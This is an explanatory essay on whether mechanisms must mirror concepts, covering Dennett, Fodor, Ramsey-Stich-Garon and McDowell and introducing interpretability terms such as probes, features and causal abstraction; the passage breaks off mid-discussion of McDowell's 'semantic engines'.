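# Must a mechanism mirror the concepts it makes possible? Personal and subpersonal explanation, and how to read the insides of neural networks

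## What does it mean to explain a capacity by its parts?

People can add numbers, recognise faces, follow directions and wonder whether it will rain. Philosophers call these abilities capacities, as distinct from any one occasion of using them. Many human capacities involve concepts. For example, nobody can wonder whether it will rain without some concept of rain. Something in the brain makes such thinking possible, and philosophers disagree about what that machinery has to be like. Some hold that it must contain parts that correspond to the concepts and combine as the concepts combine in thought. Others hold that machinery can make conceptual thought possible without resembling it.

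The disagreement has also been a practical one since researchers began to examine artificial neural networks, which are computer programs that process information through many simple, connected numerical units. Researchers sometimes find a pattern inside a network that they can label with a familiar word, and they then have to decide whether the pattern is a concept that the network uses.

### Pain and the nerves

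The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew the distinction on which this debate rests in his 1969 book *Content and Consciousness*, using pain as his example. Suppose someone touches a hot pan and pulls her hand away because it hurts. In a passage quoted in Hornsby's *Personal and Sub-personal* (2000), Dennett holds that explanations of this kind soon come to an end, once we have said that the person is in pain, that she knows where it hurts, and that the pain made her react. To explain more, we have to describe the nerves that carry signals from the skin and to the muscles. Dennett placed the pain at "the explanatory level of people and their sensations and activities", now usually called the personal level. He placed the nerves at the subpersonal level, the level of the person's parts and their operations.

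Dennett also held that anyone who turns to the nerves is no longer talking about pain. Hornsby defends this early view by contrasting people with gases. Physicists can re-explain the laws relating a gas's pressure, volume and temperature by the motion of its molecules, but Hornsby argues that nobody will re-explain a person's action in that way. Facts about nerve signals can account for the movement of a hand, but they do not show why moving it was an understandable thing to do, which a personal explanation has to show.

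Dennett may not have meant the distinction to have this consequence everywhere. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* (2026), a conference abstract, compares his treatment of pain with two other passages from the same book. In the passage on reasons, Dennett writes that a reason is somebody's real reason for acting only if an event with that content is among the information-processing events that cause the action, so the personal explanation does have an inner counterpart. In the passage on awareness, he replaces the everyday word "aware" with two technical terms, only one of which requires that a language system inside the person can report the experience. Facts about parts then help to decide when a term for whole persons applies. Three passages from one book are limited evidence, but they show that a philosopher can accept the distinction without having settled whether inner parts match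 what the person thinks.

### Horizontal and vertical explanation

The pain example gives two descriptions but does not yet show how a description of parts could explain anything about a person. To explain how it could, Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, contrasts horizontal and vertical explanations, a distinction that applies well beyond psychology. A horizontal explanation accounts for a particular event by citing earlier events. For example, the window broke because somebody threw a stone at it. A vertical explanation accounts for a feature of a thing by citing the thing's components. For example, the glass shatters the way it does because of its molecular structure. The names come from the habit of drawing time from left to right and small things underneath large ones.

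Everyday explanations of what people do are mostly horizontal, meaning that they explain an action by what came before it. For example, a man took an umbrella because he believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Earlier events may also explain how a child learned mental arithmetic, but to explain what goes on in the child now that makes the arithmetic possible, we have to look at components.

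Drayson also uses the contrast to define personal and subpersonal explanation, but these definitions face counterexamples. *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) gives the example of Paul, who can reliably identify flying mammals because he knows that bats are the only ones and knows what bats look like. This explanation is plainly about Paul as a whole person, yet it does not seem to cite earlier events. Other explanations describe a sequence of events but mention only parts, such as accounts of how a series of specialised subsystems in a hearer works out what a speaker has said.

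The same article offers a better definition, which sorts claims by their subject matter. A claim is personal if it is obviously about a person's mental events or intentional actions to anyone who fully understands it. It is subpersonal if it is obviously, to anyone who fully understands it, about a person's parts or internal organisation. The definition requires obviousness because some philosophers think that a belief simply is a state of a person's internal organisation. They may be right, but someone can fully understand the sentence "Paul believes that snow is white" and still deny that it describes such a state, so these philosophers and their opponents can both classify the sentence as personal.

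### Dividing a capacity among simpler parts

Psychologists and engineers usually construct vertical explanations by functional analysis. They divide a capacity into simpler capacities, assign each to a subsystem, and repeat the procedure on the subsystems. Drayson traces the use of functional analysis in psychology to Deutsch (1960) and Attneave (1961), and notes that it works equally well for a car's fuel injection or a cow's digestion.

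In 1978 Dennett gave an example from artificial intelligence. A researcher wants a computer to understand questions in English. She divides this problem into recognising that a sentence is a question, telling subjects from predicates, and ignoring irrelevant ways of parsing the sentence. "Recognising" and "ignoring" are still psychological words, so she keeps dividing the tasks until she reaches operations that a machine can obviously carry out. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch treated human working memory in a similar way in 1974. In their model one component stores and rehearses speech-like sounds, another handles visual and spatial information, and a third coordinates the two. A person relies on all three to do a sum in her head, although none of them does sums itself.

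Followers of Wittgenstein have objected that psychologists who work like this misuse words, because only a whole living being can recognise or decide. To them, saying that a piece of brain decides is like calling a single hydrogen atom wet because water is wet. Dennett answered that parts of brains turn out to do things so similar to guessing and deciding that we may extend those words to cover them. *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* points out that he rejected such talk about subsystems in 1969 but fully endorsed it by 1978.

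Another objection is that such explanations are circular. If a small recogniser inside the head explains how a person recognises faces, something must explain the small recogniser, and so on without end. Attneave saw that no regress follows as long as each part is less capable than the whole it helps to explain. The analysis must also end in parts that mechanical or biological laws can explain without psychological description. This answer doesn't depend on the one about words. Drayson observes that even if it is correct to say that a brain region recognises faces, how much this explains is a further question.

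Functional analysis requires only that the parts together produce the capacity. It does not require one component per belief, desire or concept. In *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, Drayson makes this point about theories of the mind in general, noting that philosophers who want an inner counterpart for each belief have to add a further claim, as William Lycan and Jerry Fodor both do. Fodor, for instance, holds that to have a belief is to stand in a computational relation to an inner representation.

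Even with this addition, each belief has a counterpart among the inner states, but many inner states have no counterpart among the beliefs. Theories of early vision describe computations that turn light intensities into information about edges and surfaces, yet people can see well without having any beliefs about the equations involved. According to Noam Chomsky's theory of language, speakers have stored grammatical rules that they cannot consult or reason from. The philosopher Stephen Stich called states of this kind subdoxastic, from the Greek word for belief. Dennett draws a related distinction in *Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, where he argues that what a person is conscious of depends on what the person has access to, and that information only some part of the person can reach does not count.

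### Content, vehicle and two aims of explanation

The content of a thought or other representation is what it is about, or what would have to be the case for it to be true. Its vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content. The sentence "Snow is white" has the same content in blue ink, in chalk and on a hard disk, although these vehicles have hardly any physical properties in common. A vehicle also need not share the properties of what it represents; a short paragraph, for example, can describe a long war. Philosophers including Ruth Millikan and Susan Hurley have warned against assuming that what is true of the vehicle is true of the content, or the reverse. Whether inner parts mirror concepts is a question about vehicles. An example is whether the state that carries the thought that snow is white has one component for snow and another for white.

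Explanations of a capacity can also differ in aim. An enabling explanation describes what makes the capacity possible in a given system, while a constitutive explanation describes what having the capacity consists in. A chess computer's circuits enable it to castle, but the rules of chess determine what castling consists in by specifying how the king and the rook may move. Replacing every chip with one of a different design would change what enables the computer to castle, but not what castling is. John McDowell, whose view of persons is close to Hornsby's, uses "enabling" for what subpersonal accounts can contribute to the understanding of thought.

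The word "constitutive" can mislead here. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon applied it to explanations that cite a thing's components, and Drayson mentions his usage as related to her own term "vertical". An account of the circuits is constitutive in Salmon's sense, but not in the sense that contrasts with "enabling".

### What an isomorphism is

Dennett considered the idea that mind and brain might match each other even before his 1969 book. In his 1965 Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Mind and the Brain*, he named "some sort of isomorphism" as one of the few relations that could hold between mental and physical events if one takes mental events for granted, which he preferred not to do. He proposed instead that brain mechanisms could produce all the reports people give of their inner lives, though nothing in those mechanisms resembled a thought or an image closely enough to be identified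 with it. He said openly that his hypotheses about the brain rested mainly on philosophy and cybernetics, so the thesis describes a possibility rather than a finding about brains.

An isomorphism is a one-to-one match between two sets of items that preserves the relations among them. The hours on a 12-hour clock and the turns of its hour hand provide a simple case, with 30 degrees for each hour. Nine hours after 5 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, so on the clock 5 + 9 gives 2. The matching turns are 150 and 270 degrees, which add up to 420. A full circle of 360 degrees brings the hand back to its starting point, so the hand comes to rest at 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is the turn for 2. The same holds for every other pair of hours. If f(h) stands for a turn of 30 × h degrees, with full circles dropped, then

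f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b).

Adding the hours and then converting the sum into a turn gives the same result as converting each number of hours into a turn and then adding the turns.

A one-to-one match alone shows very little. Twelve playing cards also match the twelve hours, but nothing about the cards corresponds to addition unless somebody invents a rule for combining them. There are 479,001,600 ways to pair the twelve hours with the twelve turns, and only four of them preserve addition. For example, if each hour corresponds to a turn of 150 degrees instead of 30, then 5 corresponds to 30 degrees, 9 to 270 and 2 to 300, so the turns for 5 and 9 still add up to the turn for 2. Because more than one pairing preserves addition, an isomorphism does not by itself settle what each position of the hand stands for.

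A match may also be many-to-one. Suppose a clockmaker adds a counter that records the hand's total rotation in degrees, without resetting after each full circle. Totals of 60, 420 and 780 degrees now all correspond to 2 o'clock. The match still preserves addition, since 150 degrees (5 o'clock) plus 270 degrees (9 o'clock) makes 420 degrees (2 o'clock). Brains are probably more like the counter than the dial. They are hardly ever in the same state twice, so if any brain state corresponds to the thought that it is 2 o'clock, a great many must. Writers who say that a mechanism "mirrors" something may mean an isomorphism or one of these looser matches, and they do not always specify which.

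### What is supposed to mirror what

The word "mirroring" also covers matches between different pairs of things. In the philosophical dispute about concepts, it usually means a match between an agent's inner parts and the structure of the agent's thought. The question is then whether the same inner component is at work when a person thinks that snow is white and when they later think that milk is white. In other discussions, the match is between representations and the world, as when the junctions on a street map correspond to the junctions in a city. Researchers who study neural networks often mean a match between a network and a higher-level model of it, which is a simpler description (such as a short series of steps) meant to capture what the network computes.

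Each of these can occur without the others. The rings of a tree match the years of its life, though trees have no thoughts. A pocket calculator matches a model on which it adds binary digits, though the person using it thinks in tens. Somebody could have a separate inner component for every concept and still be wrong about nearly everything, so that the parts matched their thoughts but not the world. If a researcher found that a network's states for various cities were arranged like the cities on a globe, that would be a match with the world. Showing that the network has thoughts about cities, or that those thoughts have parts, would take a further argument.

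Claims about inner parts and the structure of thought also differ in strength. A philosopher may claim that no agent can have a conceptual capacity without parts that match that structure. She may allow that an agent could have the capacity without matching parts, but claim that nobody could then explain it, because the connections among the agent's thoughts would look like coincidence. Or she may claim only that human beings, or some particular network, do in fact have matching parts.

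The claim that a system has parts matching its concepts needs different evidence from the claim that conceptual thought requires such parts. Feathers help explain how birds fly, and every bird has them, but flight does not require feathers, since bats fly without them. Similarly, finding matching parts in the human brain would not show that conceptual thought requires them. One clear case of a thinker without such parts would refute that requirement. Failing to find matching parts in a system is evidence that it lacks them, but someone who holds that thought requires them can accept this result and conclude that the system does not think.

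### The vocabulary of network interpretation

Researchers can inspect an artificial network much more closely than a brain, because they can record every number inside it. When a network processes an input, such as a sentence or a picture, each of its units takes on a numerical value. These values, called activations, change from one input to the next. The weights, which determine how strongly one unit affects another, stay the same once training is over.

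A group of 1,000 units produces a list of 1,000 activations, which we can think of as a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed proportion in which the activations rise and fall together. For example, if two units have activations of 3 and 1, and a direction has the components 0.6 and 0.8, the activations extend 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 along that direction. This value depends on both activations, so neither unit holds it by itself.

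A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction, that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. If the value along some direction is high whenever a text mentions Paris and low otherwise, they may call it a Paris feature. At this stage, their name for it is based only on a correlation.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. For example, they might collect the activations for several thousand sentences, label each sentence as past or present tense, and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe also succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry information about tense. This doesn't show that the network uses that information. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, even though the child doesn't use those bones to work out her age.

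A probe looks for something the researcher has chosen in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidates. It is a second network that researchers train to approximate the original network's activations by combining a few features at a time from a large learned set. Researchers then look at the inputs for which each feature is strongest and try to name it.

An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's activations, made to see what they cause. Researchers may set a feature to zero, increase it, or copy in activations from a different input, and compare the outputs. The clock shows how such a test can support a higher-level model. Suppose a machine adds 5 and 9 by turning a wheel 150 degrees and then 270. If the machine uses the 270-degree turn as the 9, replacing it with a 90-degree turn should have the same effect as replacing the 9 with a 3. The model predicts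 5 + 3 = 8, and the wheel stops at 240 degrees, the turn for 8. A simple high-level model is a causal abstraction of a network when interventions on the model correctly predict the effects of matching interventions on the network. A probe could read the 9 equally well from a gauge on the side of the machine that also moved to 270 degrees for every 9. But the gauge would fail the intervention test, because moving it by hand would leave the answer unchanged.

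## Can a belief be real if nothing inside states it?

A psychologist can divide a capacity among simpler parts without assigning one part to each belief. Dennett went further and argued that a person or machine can really have a belief that none of its parts explicitly represents. His best-known example is a chess program.

### A program that brings its queen out early

In "A Cure for the Common Code?", a 1977 essay reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett gives the example of a programmer who said of a chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". Chandler (2000) explains in *On Being Inexplicit* that the program played as if it were following such an instruction, but nothing in it represented queens or earliness as such an instruction would.

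Chandler also describes a mechanism, suggested by the philosopher Robert Cummins, that could produce this behaviour. The program is biased towards moving low-ranking pieces and towards making aggressive moves. Low-ranking pieces can seldom make aggressive moves near the start of a game, so the high-ranking pieces tend to come out early.

A made-up scoring rule shows how this could work. Suppose the program gives a move 10 points for each enemy piece or pawn that the moved piece then attacks, and subtracts the moved piece's usual value (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for the queen). Both players begin by advancing the pawn in front of the king two squares. White's queen can now move to the edge of the board and attack three pawns at once, which scores 30 − 9 = 21. Knights, bishops and pawns can each attack at most one enemy pawn on this move, so a knight or bishop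 scores at most 7 and a pawn at most 9. The program therefore brings the queen out on the second move, even though the rule subtracts the most for the queen.

The programmer's remark would help anyone preparing to play against this program. They can expect it to bring its queen out early, attack the queen with less valuable pieces, and develop their own position while the program uses its moves to retreat. They can do this without seeing the code, and in positions nobody has tried before.

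Someone who searched the code for a matching sentence would miss all this. The only number in it that concerns the queen is the 9-point deduction, from which they might infer that the program keeps its queen at home. They could predict every move exactly by working out the scores, but they would have to repeat the calculation for each new position, and the results would not show them what the moves have in common. Another program might bring its queen out early because of quite different rules, and the programmer's remark would be true of that program too.

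Such a program lacks what Dennett later called explicit representation. Under his 1982 definition, which Chandler quotes, a system represents information explicitly only if it contains a physically structured item, such as a formula, that has an interpretation and is located where it can affect what the system does. The system must also have a mechanism for reading the item. Dennett called information implicit if it follows logically from what the system represents explicitly. He used "tacit" for cases like a pocket calculator, which conforms to the rules of arithmetic without looking them up.

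### The intentional stance

The programmer was taking what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose. We then predict that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

Dennett contrasted this with two other ways of predicting. From the physical stance, we predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, their voltages and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume the machine works as its makers intended and predict the move from its program. From the intentional stance, we only need to ask what a player who wanted to win would do. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) estimated that the intentional stance usually rules out about 90 per cent of the legal moves in chess. It often does better outside chess. If somebody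 throws a brick at a man, we can predict that he will duck, but nobody could predict it by tracing light from the brick to his eyes and signals from his eyes to his muscles.

The physical stance gives more accurate predictions when we can use it, but the calculations are usually far too long. The intentional stance is sometimes pointless. We could say that a thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer, but we would learn nothing we didn't already know from its design.

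Dennett's intentional stance allows for individual quirks, and one of his examples is a woman who believes she should get her queen out early. The programmer's remark can therefore fit the stance, even though an ideal chess player would not hold that belief. But we can recognise such a quirk only in a player who is otherwise fairly rational. If the program moved at random, we could not infer anything about what it thought from an early queen move.

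### When is a pattern real?

A sceptic could accept that the stance is useful and still call the beliefs a convenient fiction. Dennett's answer in *Real Patterns* begins with a much simpler case than belief. He printed several small pictures, each with 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Every row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so each picture showed five black bars. He then added random errors to the pictures in different amounts.

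Listing the dots of such a picture one by one takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett borrowed a definition of randomness from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, under which a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the full list. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description.

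Information theory allows us to calculate the saving. If noise flips each dot independently with probability p, the best code for the exceptions needs on average about 900 × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Listing the exceptions takes about 73 bits with 1 per cent noise and about 730 with 25 per cent. Both are shorter than the full list, even with the few bits needed to describe the bars. With 50 per cent noise, the exceptions alone take 900 bits. Describing the bars then saves no bits, so by Dennett's test the picture no longer contains them.

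Very different machinery can produce the same pattern. A simple program drew the first set of bars with sharp edges and added the noise afterwards. For a second set, Dennett scattered black dots most thickly around five positions, with no edges. He then had a program pick narrow vertical strips, each three dots high, at random and give all the dots in a strip the majority colour. After many repetitions, fairly sharp bars appeared, although no step specified a bar. A careful observer could still tell the sets apart, since the edges in the second were often slightly out of place, but for many purposes it would be reasonable to ignore this and describe both as bars.

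Dennett thought that beliefs might resemble the second set. On this view, brain activity has no sharp divisions corresponding to "she believes this" and "she believes that", and beliefs look so definite partly because we report them in separate words. The order in people's behaviour would come from many small processes that evolution and learning have shaped to work well together. Birds' wings similarly conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

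### A chess player made of dots

Dennett took his next example from the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. At each tick, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it is on at the next tick, and otherwise it is off. These rules determine everything that happens, and every cell is visible.

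Yet people who watch the grid soon start talking about things larger than single cells. A group of five cells called a glider travels diagonally across the grid, although no cell ever moves. Another group, called an eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks. In principle, one could use such parts to build a universal computer, which can run any program, including one that plays chess. By one estimate, a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10 trillion cells. An observer who realised that the cells were running a chess program could work out White's best move in their head, instead of having to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

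This makes a good case that patterns invisible at the lowest level can be real, but it does not show that a belief can lack an inner counterpart. A chess program running on such a computer would contain symbols for the pieces and their positions, and some of these might match what the player believes about the board. Dennett still needs cases like the early queen to show that a belief can exist without a matching symbol.

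Dennett's test also allows two incompatible patterns to be real at once. He imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, who ascribe somewhat different beliefs to a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well, and each treats his own failed predictions as noise. They might even disagree about whether she will kill herself. If Brown predicted that she would and she did, that would not prove he had understood her better overall. Dennett accepted that there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

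Many readers have wondered how realist Dennett's view is. Millhouse (2021) finds his commitment to realism unclear and proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system has the pattern in a strong sense, a short program can compute the interpretation. This test would rule out an interpretation that finds chess moves in a cloud of gas only by using an enormous list of special rules.

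### Fodor's demand for an explicit representation

Fodor defended a much stronger realism in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He held that every belief involves a relation to an inner representation and, as Chandler reports, that the reverse is also true. He argued separately that these representations form a language of thought.

Fodor's case against Dennett begins with the idea that beliefs explain actions by helping to cause them. A man may have two good reasons for going to a party and go because of only one of them, so a belief that would make sense of his going explains it only if it contributed to it. For that to happen, Fodor thought, something in the man must carry the content of the belief and take part in producing his action. He concluded that a belief must be explicitly tokened (a token is a particular occurrence of a representation) to act as a cause, and summed this up as "No Intentional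 Causation without Explicit Representation".

Fodor therefore did not accept the chess program as a counterexample. Nothing in the program explicitly represents the thought that the queen should come out early, so on his view no such thought causes its moves. Chandler reports that Fodor and Cummins both treated the tendency as procedural knowledge, meaning know-how built into the way a system works. The made-up program above fits this description. It would have to store the positions of the pieces explicitly, because the scoring rule operates on them, but its tendency to bring the queen out early just results from how the rule works.

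Fodor could also explain why the programmer's remark sounds natural. People used the word "water" long before chemists discovered that it is H₂O, and they applied it to many impure liquids. The discovery showed which samples were the central cases and why the others behaved somewhat like them. Similarly, Fodor expected psychologists to find that the central cases of belief involve explicit representations. We could then still talk about the beliefs of chess programs, but doing so would not explain anything.

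Fodor needs an independent reason to think that content can affect behaviour only through a token. Otherwise, he could use this reply to dismiss any awkward example as not a central case. In his *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988), Dennett mainly objects that the book never shows that the usefulness of talk about beliefs supports Fodor's kind of realism. Dennett agreed that we cannot manage without such talk. He even thought it made sense for scientists to try Fodor's theory first, because it was bold and simple, though a theory worth trying may still be false. Biologists had similarly learned a great deal by treating genes as separate units written in DNA, although the details later turned out to be messier.

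Dennett also rejected the charge that beliefs without tokens would have no effects. He asked readers to imagine a sign saying "Free Lunch" in a restaurant window in New York, and the same sign in Tokyo. It would draw a bigger crowd in New York, where more passers-by would come to believe they could eat for nothing. Changing the colour of the letters would make much less difference than changing what the sign meant to people. Dennett thought that anyone who finds such a predictive pattern, and can test it by varying the conditions, has found a cause, even without knowing how the brain stores the belief.

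The example shows that we can discover what beliefs do without looking inside anyone's head. But Fodor would say that the sign works because it produces an explicit representation in each customer, and nothing in the example rules that out. So Dennett has to argue that a testable pattern is enough for causation, even when no single inner state carries the content. In the chess program, for instance, we could change the scoring rule and see the early queen moves disappear. Fodor could reply that this shows only that the rule causes the moves. He could add that the supposed belief is our summary of the rule's effects.

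### A network with no separate beliefs

*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) presents a very different challenge. Folk psychology is our everyday way of explaining people by their beliefs and desires. Connectionism is the attempt to model the mind with neural networks, and eliminativism is the view that beliefs and desires do not exist. The paper argues that if a certain kind of connectionist model correctly describes human memory, there are no beliefs.

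Ramsey and colleagues begin with what they take common sense to say about beliefs. One assumption is that people can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. Henry, for example, may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Another is that one belief can be at work while another is idle. Suppose Inspector Clouseau hears a butler claim that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. If he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. Common sense assumes that one of these explanations is usually the correct one. Ramsey and colleagues call these assumptions propositional modularity, the view that beliefs are separable states, each of which has a content and can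 act as a cause.

They then trained a small network, Network A, to judge simple statements about animals. It had 16 input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. They trained it on ten true statements, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". Each statement was written as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the rest. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly judged two statements it had not been trained on, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

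If every unit was connected to every unit in the next layer, Network A had 68 weights and five biases, which are fixed amounts added to a unit's input. Ramsey and colleagues could not identify any one of these that stored the fact that dogs have fur. Many of the weights contributed to every answer, and each helped to store many statements. The researchers therefore thought it made no sense to ask which stored statement had produced a particular answer.

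For comparison, Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B on the same 16 statements and one more, "Fish have eggs". Network B differed from Network A throughout, and no part of the difference corresponded to the new statement. In an older kind of memory model, which gives each statement its own node in a diagram, adding a statement would only add a node and its links. Both networks could model someone who believes that dogs have fur, yet Ramsey and colleagues found no shared feature, in connectionist terms, that could count as that belief.

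This comparison is weaker than it looks. Training usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same 16 statements could also differ throughout. The differences between A and B therefore do not show by themselves how either network stores a particular statement. The argument depends more on the claim that nobody can separate the stored statements within a single network. It runs as follows:

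1. Beliefs, as common sense understands them, are separable inner states that have content and act as causes.
2. Networks like A and B contain no such states.
3. If networks of this kind are the best models of human memory, people contain no such states either.
4. In that case, nothing in people is enough like a belief to count as one, so there are no beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues did not claim that human memory works like this. They also answered several attempts to find beliefs in the network. One was that a belief is the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network receives the statement. But a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, whereas the pattern lasts only as long as the input. Another was that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern. Dispositions last, but in Network A they all depend on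 the same weights, so one cannot be active while another is inactive. Some critics thought the network might store its statements separately in a way nobody had noticed. Ramsey and colleagues admitted this was possible and would seriously damage their argument, but they saw no reason to expect it.

### What each side has to defend

Dennett and other critics doubted that such networks could grow from a handful of statements to many thousands. Much larger networks have since learned far more than that, so there is now little reason for this doubt. Dennett's more lasting reply is that beliefs don't have to be separable inner states. Chandler quotes him describing realism about beliefs as "discrete internal states" as his "chief stalking horse". If a belief is a pattern in what someone does and is disposed to do, then failing to find it among the weights does not show that it is missing.

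Dennett replied to Ramsey, Stich and Garon in *Two Contrasts* (1991), where he agreed that any part of folk psychology might turn out to be wrong but expected folk psychology as a whole to last. According to the University of Hong Kong lecture notes *Dennett's Response to Eliminativism*, he regarded it as more a craft than a theory. People jump back when water runs towards the edge of a table, but stay where they are if the table has a raised rim. They react quickly and usually correctly, even if their ideas about liquids are wrong. Similarly, people could be good at using beliefs to predict one another but mistaken about what beliefs are.

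In *Real Patterns*, Dennett responds to the philosopher Paul Churchland, who expected neuroscientists to find a description of people so much better that we would stop talking about beliefs. Dennett accepted that a complete description of the brain would predict some things we now dismiss as noise. But he argued that if it was nearly as long as a list of every nerve cell's activity, nobody could use it in place of talk about beliefs.

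Ramsey, Stich and Garon therefore have to defend the step from "no separable inner states" to "no beliefs". Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers had been badly wrong about the planets, but not that there were no planets. Chemists, however, concluded that phlogiston, the substance burning materials were supposed to give off, did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues discuss both kinds of case and concede that nobody has a general rule for telling them apart. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* makes a similar point about tables and chairs. Quantum physics does not confirm our everyday picture of them, but that does not mean they don't exist.

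Fodor's theory and the network argument both assume that real beliefs must be inner causes. Fodor thought that people have such causes, while Ramsey, Stich and Garon left open whether connectionists would show that they don't. Dennett rejects the shared premise, but he must then explain what common sense seems to get right about Clouseau. If a belief is only a pattern in behaviour, it is hard to say what makes it true that Clouseau relied on the hotel and not the train. Asking him what he would have concluded if the hotel had been open doesn't help, because he would still have known about the train. In 1969 Dennett himself had looked for a person's real reason among the inner events that caused the action. His later view allows him to say that such questions sometimes have no answer, as with Brown and Jones. Anyone who is sure that they do have answers can instead use the network argument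 to conclude that human memory does not work like Network A, as Ramsey and colleagues expected Fodor to do.

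## Does a mechanism that makes thought possible also say what thought is?

If neuroscientists found exactly the inner representations that Fodor expected, they would know a great deal about how people manage to think. According to John McDowell, they would still not know what thinking consists in. He argued this in "The Content of Perceptual Experience" (1994), which Noe and Thompson (2002) reprinted in *Vision and Mind*. The essay is mainly about perception and criticizes an account of consciousness that Dennett published in 1978.

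### Dennett's flow chart

In "Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness", Dennett tried to explain why people are conscious of some of the information in their brains but not the rest. He described the mind with a flow chart in which perceptual systems turn sensory data into information about the surroundings. A short-term memory, labelled M, stores the results and feeds them to a system that controls speech. On this account, a person is conscious of whatever content is available for her to report, even if she never reports it.

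For example, a woman looking at a book can report that there is a page in front of her, but not the calculations her visual system used to locate its edges. Dennett would ascribe content to her inner states in both cases, but only the content about the page is available to her speech system. On this view, her consciousness of the page is nothing more than her access to some of the content that her subpersonal systems have produced.

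Dennett added that she has access only to this content, not to the structure of the states that carry it. McDowell agreed. The visual system may start from something like a flat picture of light intensities, but people who look around a room see the room, not a picture of it. Dennett also proposed, as a "bold hypothesis," that each of us is a realization of the flow chart, and that there is something it is like to be us because of this.

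### Seeing a cat and suspecting one

McDowell first objected to Dennett's description of what seeing is like. Dennett had compared it to the sudden feeling that someone is looking over your shoulder. When he saw the pages in front of him, Dennett wrote, his visual system gave him a "presentiment" that they were there. In seeing, the cause of the presentiment is obvious, but the experience does not include that cause.

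McDowell's counterexample is a person who looks at a cat and thinks, "That cat is asleep." Her thought is about one particular cat because she can see it. A presentiment could give her at most the thought that some cat of a certain description is asleep in a certain place. A more detailed description would still pick out whichever cat happened to fit it. She could suppose that one particular cat had caused her presentiment, but people who can see a cat don't need a hypothesis to think about it.

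Dennett could not fix this by having the visual system report the cause as well. The system can distinguish scenes with cats from scenes without them, more or less reliably, but it can't detect whether a message has the right sort of cause. If it added "this message was caused by the fact it reports" to every message, the addition would usually be true, but the person would learn nothing from it.

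This objection draws on an old argument about knowledge. David Hume showed that if experience never puts us in contact with objects, we cannot soundly reason from it to knowledge of them. Immanuel Kant accepted this and concluded that experiences must already be encounters with objects. McDowell agrees with Kant, but many philosophers do not, partly because someone who hallucinates a cat may be unable to tell her experience from actually seeing one. McDowell's case against Dennett would be fragile if it depended on this dispute, but his discussion of frogs does not depend on it.

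### What the frog's eye tells the frog

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues published "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain". Dennett preferred Michael Arbib's suggestion that the eye tells the frog, because biologists want to understand the lives of frogs and not just what their parts do. McDowell thought the original title had the advantage of making clear that one part of the frog is signalling to another. If the eye signals to the part that controls movement that there is a bug-like object to the left, it does not automatically follow that the frog has learned this.

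Dennett held that a person learns what her speech system has access to. This answer can't apply to frogs, which have no speech system. McDowell thought that a frog has access to its pond, and he found it ludicrous to say that it learns about the pond by gaining access to states inside itself. He concluded that people, too, have access to their surroundings and don't perceive them by looking inwards.

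McDowell therefore distinguished the description in which the eye tells the brain something from the one in which the environment tells the frog something, by making its features apparent to an animal with eyes of that kind. Both use "tell" as a metaphor, but the second expresses a literal truth, that the frog becomes informed that something is moving nearby. McDowell thought that the first expressed no such literal truth about content.

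To decide what a frog becomes informed of, we have to consider both how it lives and what its eyes can do. The frog's visual equipment reacts to any small moving speck, though someone who watched frogs catching their food would probably say that they see bugs. McDowell therefore says that the frog learns at best that there is a bug-like object at a certain place. This is good enough for the frog, because the moving specks around it are usually bugs.

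A discovery about the machinery changed what McDowell says about the frog, and he regarded this as harmless, though it may seem to contradict his own view. He could do so because we could have learned the same thing about the frog without examining its eye. If the eye reacts to any moving speck, the frog should also snap at a pellet rolled past it, and we could have discovered this by rolling the pellet. The discovery about the eye is evidence of what the whole frog can tell apart, but it doesn't follow that the frog's seeing something consists in what goes on in its eye and brain.

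### Content "as if"

McDowell next takes up Dennett's term "syntactic engine", which means a machine whose operations depend only on the structure of its internal states and not on what they mean. A pocket calculator, for example, goes through the same steps whether its owner is adding up sheep or euros. Dennett thought that brains were syntactic engines, and McDowell agreed entirely. A nervous system knows nothing even about the light that reaches the eye, let alone about bugs. But frogs and people really do become informed of things, so they are semantic engines.

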